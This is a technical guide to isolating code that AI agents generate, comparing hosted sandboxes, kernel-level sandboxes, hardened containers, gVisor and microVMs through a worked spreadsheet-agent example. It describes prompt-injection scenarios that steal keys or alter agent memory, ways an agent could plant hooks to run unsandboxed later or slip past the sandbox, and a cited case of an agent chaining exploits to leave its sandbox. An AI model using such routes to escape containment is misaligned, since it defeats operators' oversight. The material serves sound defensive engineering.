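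Self-hosting takes staff time that is easy to underestimate. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, which covers a similar option in Claude Code, strongly recommends the hosted service to most companies and tells the rest to assign engineers to setup and maintenance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, but self-hosting does require the customer to build the image, update the workers and match capacity to demand.

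The November beta moves the session history and credentials to the customer as well, so the customer also runs a server and a PostgreSQL database. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) lists several details from the beta's documentation that the announcement leaves out. The server never deletes sessions based on age. If the customer calls Anthropic's API directly, each request includes identifiers for the session, agent and environment, which the customer cannot turn off. By default, another Claude model may answer when a safety classifier declines a request, and the switch appears only in the session record. The customer can disable this fallback.

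Customers may also have to act within eight hours if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) repeats this from a headline in The New Stack. A firm considering the beta should check its contract for this deadline, because meeting it would require having someone on call overnight.

**The user's machine.** Claude Code and Cowork run on the user's computer because their users want help with files there. OpenAI's Agents API can also use a laptop as its environment. The application's maker doesn't pay for servers, but it depends on each user to install updates. The sandbox can also keep the user's employer from monitoring the agent. Companies that tested Cowork found that their endpoint security software, which monitors programs on staff computers, could not see inside the VM. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs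 afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

The user's own computer is a poor host if the user might be hostile. The user controls it, so the developer cannot keep a company credential secret on it or rely on it to enforce the company's rules.

### Tools that still run in the developer's application

Custom tools remain client tools even when the provider hosts the sandbox. OpenAI calls them function tools in its Agents API. According to its *Architecture*, the developer's code "receives each call, runs the function, and returns its result". If the application is down, the agent may just wait.

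Remote MCP servers still run wherever their operators put them, but OpenAI's Agents API runs local ones inside the environment. With Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, the customer's worker can also serve custom tools, including ones that wrap an MCP server on the private network. On Cloudflare, these custom tools run in the customer's Worker, a program that Cloudflare hosts and that can access the other services the customer has connected to it.

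Suppose the spreadsheet firm writes a function tool called `submit_report`. Its code runs in the firm's application, outside the sandbox, even if all the Python runs at OpenAI. This lets the application hold the reporting token, so the sandbox needs neither the token nor a connection to the reporting service.

### What a customer takes on with a self-hosted sandbox

Anthropic's *Security model* divides responsibility for self-hosted sandboxes between Anthropic and the customer. Anthropic secures the session queue, isolates customers from one another on its own systems, and limits what goes into the agent's context, while the customer is responsible for nine other things.

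| Customer's responsibility | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Image and runtime | Anthropic does not inspect the image. Remove unneeded Linux privileges, avoid the administrator account and make system files read-only |
| Outgoing network traffic | The customer's firewall sets the limits. Without any, a compromised tool can contact any outside host |
| Service key | It lets a worker collect sessions and return results. Keep it in a secrets manager, and replace it at once after a suspected leak |
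| Untrusted workloads | One key covers a whole queue. Consider a separate workspace and environment for each group that must not share data |
| Per-session credentials | Each job can carry its own secret. Pass it only to that session's sandbox and never log it |
| Damage from tools | Tools have the permissions of the process that runs them. Grant few, and attach only the directories they need |
| Logs and conversations | These pass through the worker. Decide what to keep, redact or delete |
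| Memory stores | Anthropic hosts these saved notes, but the sandbox holds a copy. Remove copies that a crashed worker leaves behind, and keep sessions on a shared disk apart |
| Read-only memory | Anthropic rejects changes to the original, but commands can still alter the sandbox's copy |

Protecting the service key matters most for a firm whose customers compete with each other. If all 2,000 daily sessions used one queue and every sandbox contained the key, code from one customer's session could collect another customer's work. Daytona tells its users to keep the key on the machine that starts the sandboxes. The firm could then give each sandbox only the secret for its own session. Code in the sandbox can read OpenAI's equivalent key, but that key is less dangerous because it only permits connecting environments.

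An injected command could also change the local copy of read-only memory, and later steps in that session would read the altered version. Anthropic's remedy is to disable the bash tool and any custom tool that can write to the disk. An agent that exists to run code needs such tools, so its developer should assume that an attack can change what the agent remembers for the rest of the session.

Anthropic also names four things it cannot do for the customer:

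- It cannot know that a key has leaked. It may notice unusual use, but the customer has to revoke the key, which takes effect on the worker's next request.
- It cannot verify the worker or its image, so it would not detect malicious software that a supplier had slipped into either.
- It cannot isolate one tool from another inside the sandbox.
- It cannot enforce deletion rules once session content has reached the customer's machines.

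The term "self-hosted sandbox" may wrongly suggest that commands are isolated from the machine they run on. Anthropic's quick-start guide runs the worker directly on a Linux or macOS machine, then has the agent write that machine's kernel details to a file. This confirms that the worker is connected and that commands run on the customer's machine. Unless that machine is itself a disposable VM or container, nothing isolates it from those commands. Red Hat, which promotes its own product for this purpose, makes the same point about isolation and credentials inside the sandbox.

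### A host for the spreadsheet agent

The spreadsheet firm should start with its model provider's hosted sandbox and keep the reporting tool in its own application, because the sessions are short and independent and need little beyond Python, a file and some packages. If the firm used its own servers, it would have to build and maintain the separation between competing customers itself, and a mistake could expose one customer's payroll to another.

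The price is low at this scale. The Decoder reported a launch price for Managed Agents of $0.08 per session-hour, on top of the charge for the model. The firm's 2,000 daily sessions of 12 minutes each total 400 hours, which would cost $32 a day, or $8,000 over 250 working days. If an engineer costs the firm $150,000 a year, $8,000 would pay for about two hours of engineering a week, and the firm would still have to buy the machines to host the tools itself.

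The firm does have to change some settings. Anthropic's option for package managers allows access to 36 hosts, including GitHub, but Python's package collection needs only two. The firm can list those two by name and let the agent install packages during the session. It cannot use Anthropic's setting for installing packages in advance, because that setting requires the wider list. It also has to delete each session when the work ends and delete the uploaded spreadsheet separately.

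Privacy is the strongest reason not to use the provider's sandbox. A sandbox hosted by the provider gives it the whole spreadsheet, whereas one hosted elsewhere would send it only what the code prints. If a customer's contract forbids the provider to store the data, moving only the sandbox would not be enough, because Anthropic would still keep the conversation. The firm would also have to run the harness, either with its own software or through the November beta, and agree on retention terms for the model calls. It could not use Managed Agents for health data, because Anthropic excludes every version from the required health-privacy contract.

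The firm should use its own infrastructure if the Python code needs direct access to several internal databases, and a specialist service if it needs graphics processors or wants to switch between model providers without rebuilding the sandbox. Growth could also change the choice, because at 50 times the volume the hosting fee would reach $400,000 a year, enough to pay for a small team. If customers wanted the agent to work through folders on their own computers without uploading them, the code would have to run on those computers, and the firm's reporting token would have to stay on the firm's server.

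## Restricting programs that share the host's kernel

The provider of a hosted sandbox chooses how strongly to isolate the code. A firm that runs the code on its own servers or its users' computers has to make that choice itself. The lighter options run the code on the host's kernel and restrict the requests it can make to that kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by whether the boundary lies inside a language's runtime, in the host's own kernel, or around a separate kernel.

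Suppose the spreadsheet agent reads a file with a hidden instruction, and the model then writes a script, `total.py`. The script adds up a column of `sales.csv`, as the customer asked. It also opens `keys.env`, which holds the harness's key for the model API, and connects to an attacker's server. Without a sandbox, the kernel checks only the account that the script runs under, so both extra steps succeed. A sandbox has to let the script read `sales.csv` but stop it from opening `keys.env` or connecting to the server.

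### Limits inside the language runtime

Python code opens a file by calling a function named `open`, and the interpreter, the program that runs Python code, makes the system call. A developer can therefore remove `open` and the networking modules, or replace them with versions that check each request. `total.py` would then stop with an error when it tried to open `keys.env`.

This protection is weak because the script and the restrictions share one process. Python lets running code inspect almost any object and follow its links to other objects, and some of those links lead back to the functions that the developer removed. An attacker needs only one such route that the developer failed to close. Python's maintainers once shipped a restricted mode, `rexec`, but disabled it in 2003 because they could not make it safe. NumPy and pandas, which many spreadsheet scripts use, also contain compiled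 machine code that can make system calls without going through the interpreter's checks. An interpreter written from scratch for a small part of Python avoids both problems, since it has no file functions to recover, but it can't load pandas.

WebAssembly provides a much firmer boundary. It is an instruction format that compilers can produce from languages such as C and Rust, and that a program called a runtime executes. Each module has its own block of memory, and the runtime keeps the module's reads and writes within that block. The format has no instruction for making a system call, so a module can reach the kernel only through functions that the runtime supplies.

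To run `total.py` this way, the firm needs a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. When the script opens a file, the interpreter calls the runtime's file function, which searches only the directories the firm has granted. It finds `sales.csv` but not `keys.env`. If the firm supplies no network function, the script cannot open a network connection.

The drawback of WebAssembly is that it doesn't run ordinary Linux programs. Someone first has to compile Python for it, along with every package that contains machine code. Pyodide, a build of Python for WebAssembly, includes NumPy and pandas, so it might be enough for the spreadsheet agent. But scripts in Pyodide can't start other programs, such as git or a compiler, which rules it out for most coding agents. Only two of the 22 agent sandboxes that Prasakis lists isolate code in a language runtime, although the list leans towards microVMs.

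The WebAssembly runtime is an ordinary process on the host. A flaw in the runtime could give the code inside it all of that process's access, so it makes sense to also restrict the runtime with one of the operating system's sandboxes.

### Process sandboxes on macOS and Linux

Programs can open files and network connections only through the kernel, so the kernel can restrict programs written in any language. The same restrictions apply to any other programs that a restricted program starts. Many agents instead check file access in the harness, which is weaker. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes outside input, so an attacker who takes control of that code can skip the check.

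macOS has one main mechanism for this purpose, and Linux has several that developers combine.

| Mechanism | What it checks | When | Opening `keys.env` | Connecting to the stranger's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt (macOS) | The operation and its target, against a policy attached to the process | During the system call | Fails with "operation not permitted" | Fails the same way |
| Bubblewrap (Linux) | Nothing per request, because it builds a restricted view of the system in advance | Before the script starts | The file does not exist in that view | The script has no outside network |
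| Landlock (Linux) | Directories for files, port numbers for connections | When the script opens a file or connection | Fails with "permission denied" | Fails only if the rules exclude the port |
| seccomp (Linux) | The system call's number and raw arguments | At every system call | Cannot single out this file | Can block all internet connections, but not one server |

**Seatbelt** attaches a policy to a process, and the process can never remove it. According to *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), the kernel can check such policies at around 300 points, mostly at system calls and file operations. A policy usually denies everything and then lists exceptions. A sample policy from the security company Trail of Bits begins by allowing little more than starting processes and reading file metadata, such as names and sizes. Apple considers direct use of Seatbelt deprecated and leaves most of its functions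 undocumented. Apple's own software still relies on them, so they will probably keep working, but Apple has not promised outside developers that they will.

**Bubblewrap** starts a program with an empty filesystem, to which the caller adds only what the program should see. The firm could run the script with this command:

```
bwrap --clearenv --unshare-all --new-session \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
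  --ro-bind /srv/sessions/4812 /data \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  /usr/bin/python3 /data/total.py
```

Each `--ro-bind` makes one directory visible but read-only. The script can see the installed software in `/usr` and its own session's folder, which appears as `/data`. It can't find `keys.env` because the command never adds the directory that holds that file. `--unshare-all` gives the script a separate process list and a separate network, through which it can connect only to itself. `--clearenv` removes environment variables, which might contain keys.

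Bubblewrap's developers describe it as a tool for constructing sandboxes that has no security policy of its own, so the protection depends entirely on the arguments the caller passes to it. They warn that code could gain more privileges by using anything the caller adds to the sandbox.

**Landlock** lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. The process gives the kernel a list of what it may do, and the kernel applies the list to that process and to any it starts later. The process can add restrictions afterwards but can't remove any. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes several limits that matter here:

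- The kernel checks a file when a program opens it. If the harness already has `keys.env` open and passes that open file to the script, Landlock does not stop the script from reading it.
- Network rules cover ports, not addresses. If the firm allows port 443, which most websites use, the script can reach both the package source and the stranger's server.
- Landlock can't yet restrict some file operations, such as changing a file's permissions.
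- Older kernels support fewer rules. Salaün recommends that programs drop the unsupported ones and carry on, so a program may restrict connections on a new server but not on an old one.

**Seccomp** filters system calls. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name. A seccomp filter can read that address but not the name stored there, so it can't tell `sales.csv` from `keys.env`. This limit is deliberate, because a program could otherwise change the name after the filter had checked it. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Seccomp's main use is to block system calls that a program never needs, so that the program can't exploit flaws in them.

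Agent sandboxing is less developed on Windows. Scott Logic reported in July 2026 that the Windows tools did not appear to work without extra setup, and that developers had not yet settled on a method.

### Claude Code's Bash sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, where users can add a seccomp filter. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's environment for running Linux.

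By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, whose list of allowed sites starts empty. When a command needs a new site, Claude Code normally asks the user. However, a command can read almost any file that the user can, including files that hold credentials.

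If a developer's agent ran `total.py` under these defaults, with `keys.env` in the developer's home folder, the script would read the key but could not send it to the stranger's server unless the user approved the connection. The script could still print the key, which would put it in the conversation with the model. Claude's web-fetching tool, which runs outside the sandbox, could then send the key to another site if its own permission rules allowed the request. Scott Logic also found that sandboxed commands receive the user's environment variables by default.

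A developer can tighten these defaults in the project's settings file. This version extends an example from Anthropic's *Sandboxing*:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The last two settings hide the home folder from commands but leave the project readable. Programs installed in the home folder may then need their own exceptions. `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.

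When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user or a classifier usually has to approve the retry, but an existing permission rule can also allow it. A user who once allowed all Python commands has therefore also allowed them to run unsandboxed. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, retries need no approval, and by default neither does access to new sites. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents the retries.

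Users can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox. Docker, the most widely used container software, doesn't work inside it, so many users will need to exempt it. But if they exempt `docker compose`, which follows instructions in a file, Claude can write that file and then run it with the user's full access.

Even inside the project folder, the sandbox blocks writes to files that Claude Code loads, such as its settings and its list of MCP servers. Otherwise a command could add a program for Claude Code to run later outside the sandbox. Anthropic also publishes the sandbox as a separate program, where this protection depends on the platform. Anthropic says that macOS checks each write as it happens, which protects even repositories downloaded during the session, while on Linux the list of protected files is fixed at launch and doesn't cover anything the session creates later. GitLab's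 *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that an early version of the program also failed to restrict the network when the developer allowed no sites. Anthropic has fixed that bug.

### What the 84% figure measures

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the 84% fall in permission requests comes from the company's internal use. The article doesn't give the number of users, the period, or the kind of work.

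The figure measures convenience. Claude Code stopped asking permission for most commands inside the sandbox, so the number of requests was almost certain to fall sharply if most work fitted within the sandbox's limits. The figure suggests that about five in six requests had concerned work that did. It does not measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped or would have let through.

The same article says that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". Anthropic's current documentation says more cautiously that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary." The second statement fits the default settings better, because they let a command read so much.

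### Tools outside the Bash sandbox

Claude's built-in file and web tools run outside the Bash sandbox and follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that a user sets to run automatically at certain points.

As the University of Vermont points out, an agent can reach the same file through a shell command or a file-reading tool, and a rule for one may not cover the other. If the developer blocks `keys.env` only in the sandbox's settings, Claude's Read tool can still open it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* therefore blocks credential folders twice, once for shell commands and once for the Read tool.

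Running all of Claude Code inside a sandbox, using the separate program, a container or a virtual machine, is more thorough. Anthropic says the Bash sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended work. Claude Code still needs to write to its own configuration folder when it is wrapped this way, so the developer has to block writes to the parts of that folder that could add hooks or MCP servers. Otherwise the agent could plant a command there that would run with full access the next time somebody started Claude Code without the wrapper.

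### A hardened container for the spreadsheet agent

Containers use many of the same kernel features as Bubblewrap. The main practical difference is that a container starts from an image, a package of files that includes its own copy of Python and whatever else the program needs. The host's files are absent unless somebody adds them.

Kernel namespaces restrict what a container can see. Control groups limit its memory, processor time and number of processes. Linux also divides the administrator's power into capabilities, such as the power to change network settings, and a container can run without any of them.

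Scott Logic describes containers as stronger than process sandboxes, but that depends on the configuration. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the isolation of the company's own process sandbox as "good" and that of containers as "setup dependent". If the spreadsheet firm ran its agent's code on its own servers, it could start each session with a command like this, which adapts Anthropic's sample:

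```
docker run --rm \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --network none --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,exec,nosuid,size=1g \
  --memory 2g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 100 \
  -v /srv/sessions/4812:/data:ro \
  -v /run/package-proxy.sock:/run/proxy.sock:ro \
  spreadsheet-image
```

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| `--rm` | Leftover files, because Docker deletes the container when it stops |
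| `--user 1000:1000` | The script running as the administrator, which is the default in many images |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Use of administrator powers, such as changing network settings |
| `no-new-privileges` | The script gaining privileges by starting a program that runs as another account |
| `--network none` | Direct connections to the internet or the firm's internal systems |
| `--read-only` | Changes to Python or other installed software that could affect later commands |
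| `--tmpfs` | A full disk, because the script can write only to a 1 GB folder in memory |
| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | One session taking the capacity that the others need, for example by starting endless copies of a program |
| The first `-v` | Access to other customers' spreadsheets, and changes to this one |

Docker also applies a seccomp filter by default, which blocks about 44 system calls. In this container, `total.py` can read `sales.csv` but can't find `keys.env`, because neither the image nor the added folders contain it. The script's connection to the stranger's server also fails.

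The second `-v` deliberately lets the container reach a proxy on the host through a socket, a file that programs use to exchange messages. The proxy forwards requests only to the approved package source. Python's installer needs an ordinary network address, so the image also needs a small relay that passes the installer's requests to the socket. The container needs no route to the reporting service, because the firm's application runs the `submit_report` tool outside the sandbox.

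Anthropic's sample makes the temporary folder `noexec`, which stops the kernel from running programs stored there. The spreadsheet agent can't use that setting, because it installs packages during the session and those with compiled code would not load. The firm loses little protection, because `noexec` would not stop Python scripts. To run a script, the kernel runs the Python interpreter, which is in the image and not in the temporary folder.

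This command does not meet all of the firm's requirements. Docker does not limit how long a session lasts, so the harness has to stop the container when time runs out. The harness also has to delete the uploaded spreadsheet from the host, because `--rm` removes only the container. The server needs enough memory for all open sessions. The memory limits for 50 sessions add up to 100 GB, and busy periods will need more.

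### Settings that undo the isolation

Some convenient settings cancel most of this protection. The code that starts containers should refuse them, whatever the reason for the request.

**Privileged mode** gives the container every capability, turns off the seccomp filter and exposes the host's devices, including its disks. Code running as root in such a container effectively controls the host. Developers often turn on privileged mode when a program fails under the default restrictions, but the program usually needs only one capability or device, which Docker can grant separately.

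**The container engine's socket** lets programs send commands to Docker, which normally runs with administrator rights. Code that can use the socket can make Docker start another container with any of the host's folders attached. Anthropic warns that access to the socket effectively grants access to the host. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because programs can still send commands through it. An agent that has to build or test containers should have its own engine inside a virtual machine.

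**Broad host mounts** expose files that the container was meant to hide. A developer's home folder often holds cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other machines. Making the folder read-only prevents code in the container from changing these files, but the code can still read and steal them. Even a project folder may include a `.env` file with passwords in it, so Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files that the agent needs. If a mounted folder is writable, code in the container may also change a program or start-up file that the user later runs outside the container.

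### One kernel for every session

Seatbelt, Bubblewrap and Landlock share the main weakness of containers, because the host's kernel enforces all their restrictions. If a flaw in a permitted system call lets code take control of the kernel, they all fail. Adding more restrictions helps only if they stop the code from reaching the flaw, for example by blocking the system call that contains it.

Anthropic says a kernel flaw could "theoretically" let code escape from its process sandbox. Such flaws do occur, and Bubblewrap's developers cite one from 2016 that let ordinary Linux users gain administrator rights. It came from user namespaces, the feature that lets an ordinary account create its own restricted view of the system. Debian notes that turning this feature off for ordinary users makes some attacks on the kernel harder but stops some sandboxing tools from working. Recent versions of Ubuntu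 block Bubblewrap from using user namespaces until an administrator adds an exception. Agents may also find flaws themselves. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that used a chain of vulnerabilities to leave its sandbox and reach the internet.

Whether this level of isolation is enough depends mainly on what else is on the machine. It suits a disposable server that holds no valuable data or credentials, and a developer who runs an agent on their own project and mostly wants protection from mistakes and ordinary prompt injections. Anthropic says its process sandbox "raises the bar significantly" for many such developers and for automated software builds. Anthropic's products follow a similar pattern. According to Willison (2026), Claude Code uses a process sandbox when it runs locally, claude.ai uses gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host, and Cowork uses a full virtual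 machine.

The spreadsheet firm should give each customer's session a separate kernel, not just a container. It has about 50 sessions open at once, some of its customers compete with each other, and the sessions run packages written by strangers. If the sessions shared one kernel, a single flaw in it could expose every open spreadsheet, along with the harness's keys if the harness ran on the same machine. The firm could still use containers for its own tests with invented data.

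## Giving generated code its own kernel

There are two ways to keep untrusted code away from the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program to handle the code's system calls. A virtual machine boots a second, real kernel and relies on the processor to keep it apart from the host. Both have drawbacks in speed, memory or compatibility, but these will matter less than benchmarks suggest for an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model.

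### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor's developers call the substitute kernel the Sentry. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, describe how it works. When `total.py` opens `sales.csv`, the following happens:

1. The script makes its usual system call. gVisor diverts the call to the Sentry, so the host's kernel does not carry it out.
2. The Sentry has no permission to open files on the host. It asks a helper process, the Gofer, which opens the file if it belongs to the container and passes it back.
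3. The Sentry reads the data with a system call of its own and gives it to the script.

The Gofer can't return `keys.env` because that file is not in the container. When the script tries to contact the stranger's server, the Sentry's own network software handles the request, and the request fails if the container has no network.

In 2019, gVisor's Sentry implemented 211 of Linux's 319 system calls using only 55 host calls. A seccomp filter blocked all other host calls, including those that open files and network sockets, which gVisor's engineers considered common routes of attack.

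Suppose `total.py` also tries to exploit a flaw in Linux. In a container, that flaw would be in the host's kernel. Under gVisor, the script's system calls go to the Sentry, which is different software and probably doesn't have the same flaw. The attacker first needs a flaw in the Sentry, and exploiting it gives control only of a process with very few permissions. Reaching the host takes a second flaw, in the Gofer or in one of the host calls the Sentry is allowed to make.

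However, the Sentry imitates Linux imperfectly, and software-engineering tasks that work in an ordinary container can fail under gVisor. According to the gVisor project, possible causes include system calls that behave slightly differently, missing system-information files, and timing bugs that slower calls make more likely. A developer should therefore run the agent's usual packages under gVisor before committing to it.

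According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations run at full speed because the processor executes the program's instructions directly. System calls are slower. Young and colleagues found that simple calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container. Reading small files took 11 times as long, and opening and closing a file from outside the sandbox took 216 times as long, or about half a millisecond instead of a few millionths of a second. That delay would be negligible for a script that opens one spreadsheet.

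Python packages are a bigger problem because loading one can open many files. Most of the packages in the 2019 tests took two to four times as long to load under gVisor. Keeping them in the Sentry's in-memory filesystem made loading 40% to 70% faster.

gVisor has changed since then. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, announced a faster way to intercept system calls, which the project now recommends for most users. The project's performance guide still relies mostly on data from the slower method. A more recent figure comes from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence cost 20% to 40% more. Each reply from the model took between half a second and three seconds, so the agents' users would hardly have noticed.

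Anthropic uses gVisor for code execution in claude.ai. It spent most of its security review on the newer software it had built around gVisor, because gVisor had already withstood years of attacks.

The spreadsheet firm could move its hardened container to gVisor by installing the software and adding `--runtime=runsc` to the `docker run` command. The container reaches the package proxy through a socket on the host, so an administrator would also have to enable such connections, which gVisor blocks by default.

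### MicroVMs and the processor's boundary

In a virtual machine, `total.py` makes its system calls to a complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor runs the guest's instructions directly, but it translates every memory address through tables that the hypervisor controls, so the guest cannot address the host's memory. When the guest kernel needs data from its virtual disk, the processor returns control to the host, where a program called the virtual machine monitor fetches the data and lets the guest continue.

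An attacker can still exploit a Linux flaw inside the VM, and could gain full control of the guest kernel. That exposes the spreadsheet in the same VM, which the script could already read. To reach the host or another customer, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the virtual machine monitor. A hostile guest can send malformed requests to the code behind each virtual device, so a VM with fewer devices is safer.

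Amazon Web Services built Firecracker on that principle. It gives the guest a network card, a disk, a one-button keyboard and little else. The 2020 paper *Firecracker* describes a second sandbox, the jailer, around each Firecracker process. The jailer removes the process's privileges, hides the host's files and permits only 24 system calls, plus 30 kinds of device command. Code that breaks into the Firecracker process is still confined, unless it exploits the part of the hypervisor in the host's kernel.

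Amazon's engineers measured the start-up time by booting 1,000 microVMs, 50 at a time. With Firecracker configured in advance, 99% booted within 146 milliseconds. The measurement ended when the guest's first program started, before any useful software had loaded, and the VMs had no network, which would have added about 20 milliseconds. They also used a small kernel with few drivers. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer, so a developer who runs ordinary Linux in Firecracker won't get the advertised speed.

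Each Firecracker process used about 3 MB beyond the memory assigned to its VM. Cloud Hypervisor, a related program, had an overhead of 13 MB, and QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine monitor, had 131 MB. These numbers exclude the guest kernel's memory, which comes from the VM's own allocation.

Disk and network access were much slower in a microVM than on the bare machine. A microVM could make about 13,000 small disk reads a second, compared with more than 340,000 on the bare machine, and its network carried about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44. The engineers expected to improve both, so current versions may be faster. These limits matter little when processing a spreadsheet of a few megabytes, but they could slow down compiling a large program.

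MicroVMs are more compatible with Linux software than gVisor because the guest runs real Linux. Amazon's engineers found no software that failed in a microVM, apart from programs that need special hardware. Firecracker does not support graphics processors.

Firecracker also needs a host that can run virtual machines. The cheapest cloud servers are themselves VMs, and many either can't run another VM inside them or run it slowly. Amazon runs Firecracker on physical servers for its own service. gVisor works on most Linux machines, which may be reason enough for a small firm to choose it.

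Kata Containers puts each container inside a lightweight VM, so developers can keep their usual container tools. Wang, in *Kata and gVisor A Quantitative Comparison*, expected Kata to run more programs than gVisor but use more memory. In web-server tests reported in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), Kata had the lowest throughput of the container systems compared at almost every file size.

Many companies that sell agent sandboxes use microVMs. Prasakis names E2B and Vercel Sandbox, and *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) adds Amazon's AgentCore. *Tracekit Box* (2026) explains why its developers chose a microVM. They wanted the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough for every job to have its own VM, and they wanted control over the connections between host and guest. Firecracker provides a direct channel between the two, called vsock, so the VM doesn't need an ordinary network card.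 The spreadsheet firm could use vsock for its package proxy.

### Choosing a kernel in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. Its Agent Sandbox project adds a workload type for agents, a single environment that keeps its identity and files between commands. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a hardened example. The line `runtimeClassName: gvisor` selects gVisor, and naming a Kata class there instead would give the session a VM. The example also limits the session to one processor and 1 GiB of memory, and withholds the token that would let the session's code send commands to Kubernetes.

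The project can keep a pool of sandboxes ready so that users don't wait for one to start. Each sandbox should serve only one session. If the firm returned a used sandbox to the pool, the next customer's code might find the previous customer's spreadsheet, or a program left behind might steal the next customer's data.

### Claude Cowork's full virtual machine

A full virtual machine offers more devices and can run a complete operating system. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses full VMs for agents that need Android or a graphical desktop, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026).

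Cowork uses a virtual machine for a different reason, which is that it runs on customers' own Macs and Windows PCs. Firecracker isn't available there, so Anthropic uses the virtualisation software that comes with each system. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, files and process list. Of the host's files, it can see only the folder the user selected and Cowork's `.claude` folder.

Anthropic lets the user's folder be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting is useful for office work because an agent can save a new report but can't delete old ones. The agent can still overwrite existing files, so the setting doesn't replace a backup.

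The guest kernel enforces four of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM. If an agent gained administrator access inside the VM, only the two mechanisms outside the guest kernel would be certain to hold. Anthropic therefore relied on those two and kept the other four simple. Developers can apply the same test to any VM by assuming that the attacker controls the whole guest, then counting the restrictions that remain.

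Anthropic lists a full VM boot as the drawback of this design. That is easier to accept on a desktop, where one user starts one VM and may work in it for hours, than on a server that starts 2,000 VMs a day.

### Packages take longer to load than kernels

The kernel, at 146 milliseconds for Firecracker, accounts for only a small part of the wait before an agent's code can run. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fresh sandbox needing pandas and two other large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to be ready. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15 of those seconds.

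Keeping the packages on the machine avoids the download, but Python still has to load them. In a separate test of the same three packages, loading one from disk took 1.0 to 7.3 seconds, depending on the package and whether Python had already compiled it.

A snapshot removes most of this delay. The host starts a sandbox, loads the packages, and saves a copy of the sandbox's memory. New sessions start from that copy. In the *Readie* tests, restoring a snapshot with one package loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Those sandboxes were containers, but *Aquifer* (2026) describes snapshots as the main way to start microVMs quickly. The firm should take its snapshot before any customer's file or credential enters the sandbox, because every session started from the snapshot will contain whatever was in memory.

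No snapshot will hold every package. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. So the spreadsheet agent will still need its package source, but a snapshot with pandas should avoid the wait in most sessions.

### Sizing the spreadsheet agent

The firm has an average of 50 sessions open at once. With 2,000 sessions in an eight-hour day, a new one starts about every 14 seconds.

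| Level | Published start-up time | Total for 2,000 sessions | Extra memory per sandbox | Extra memory for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container (2019) | 1.01 seconds to create and remove | 34 minutes | No extra kernel | None |
| gVisor (2019) | 1.12 seconds to create and remove | 37 minutes | 15 MB, a design target | 0.75 GB |
| Firecracker (2020) | 0.15 seconds to boot | 5 minutes | 3 MB | 0.15 GB |
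| QEMU virtual machine (2020) | About twice Firecracker's | About 10 minutes | 131 MB | 6.6 GB |

The start-up times show that the kernel adds little to the wait. Even gVisor's 37 minutes amounts to about one second per customer. If every session had to download its packages, at 17.4 seconds each, customers would wait a combined 9.7 hours a day. The start-up times do not show that a microVM is faster than a container, because the Docker and gVisor figures include Docker's own set-up and the removal of the container afterwards, while the others cover only the boot.

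The code in each session will use far more memory than the isolation does. The containers described in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at their peak, so 50 of them would need 2.5 to 10 GB. A session that loads a large spreadsheet into pandas can use much more, up to the 2 GB limit in the firm's Docker command.

The firm has to buy enough memory for its busiest hour. If customers arrived at random throughout the day, the number of open sessions would rarely exceed 75. But they are more likely to arrive together, for example at the end of the month. If the busiest hour brings twice the usual traffic, the average rises to 100 sessions, and the firm should allow for about 130. At 2 GB each, those sessions could use 260 GB. Firecracker would add 0.4 GB, gVisor 2 GB and QEMU 17 GB.

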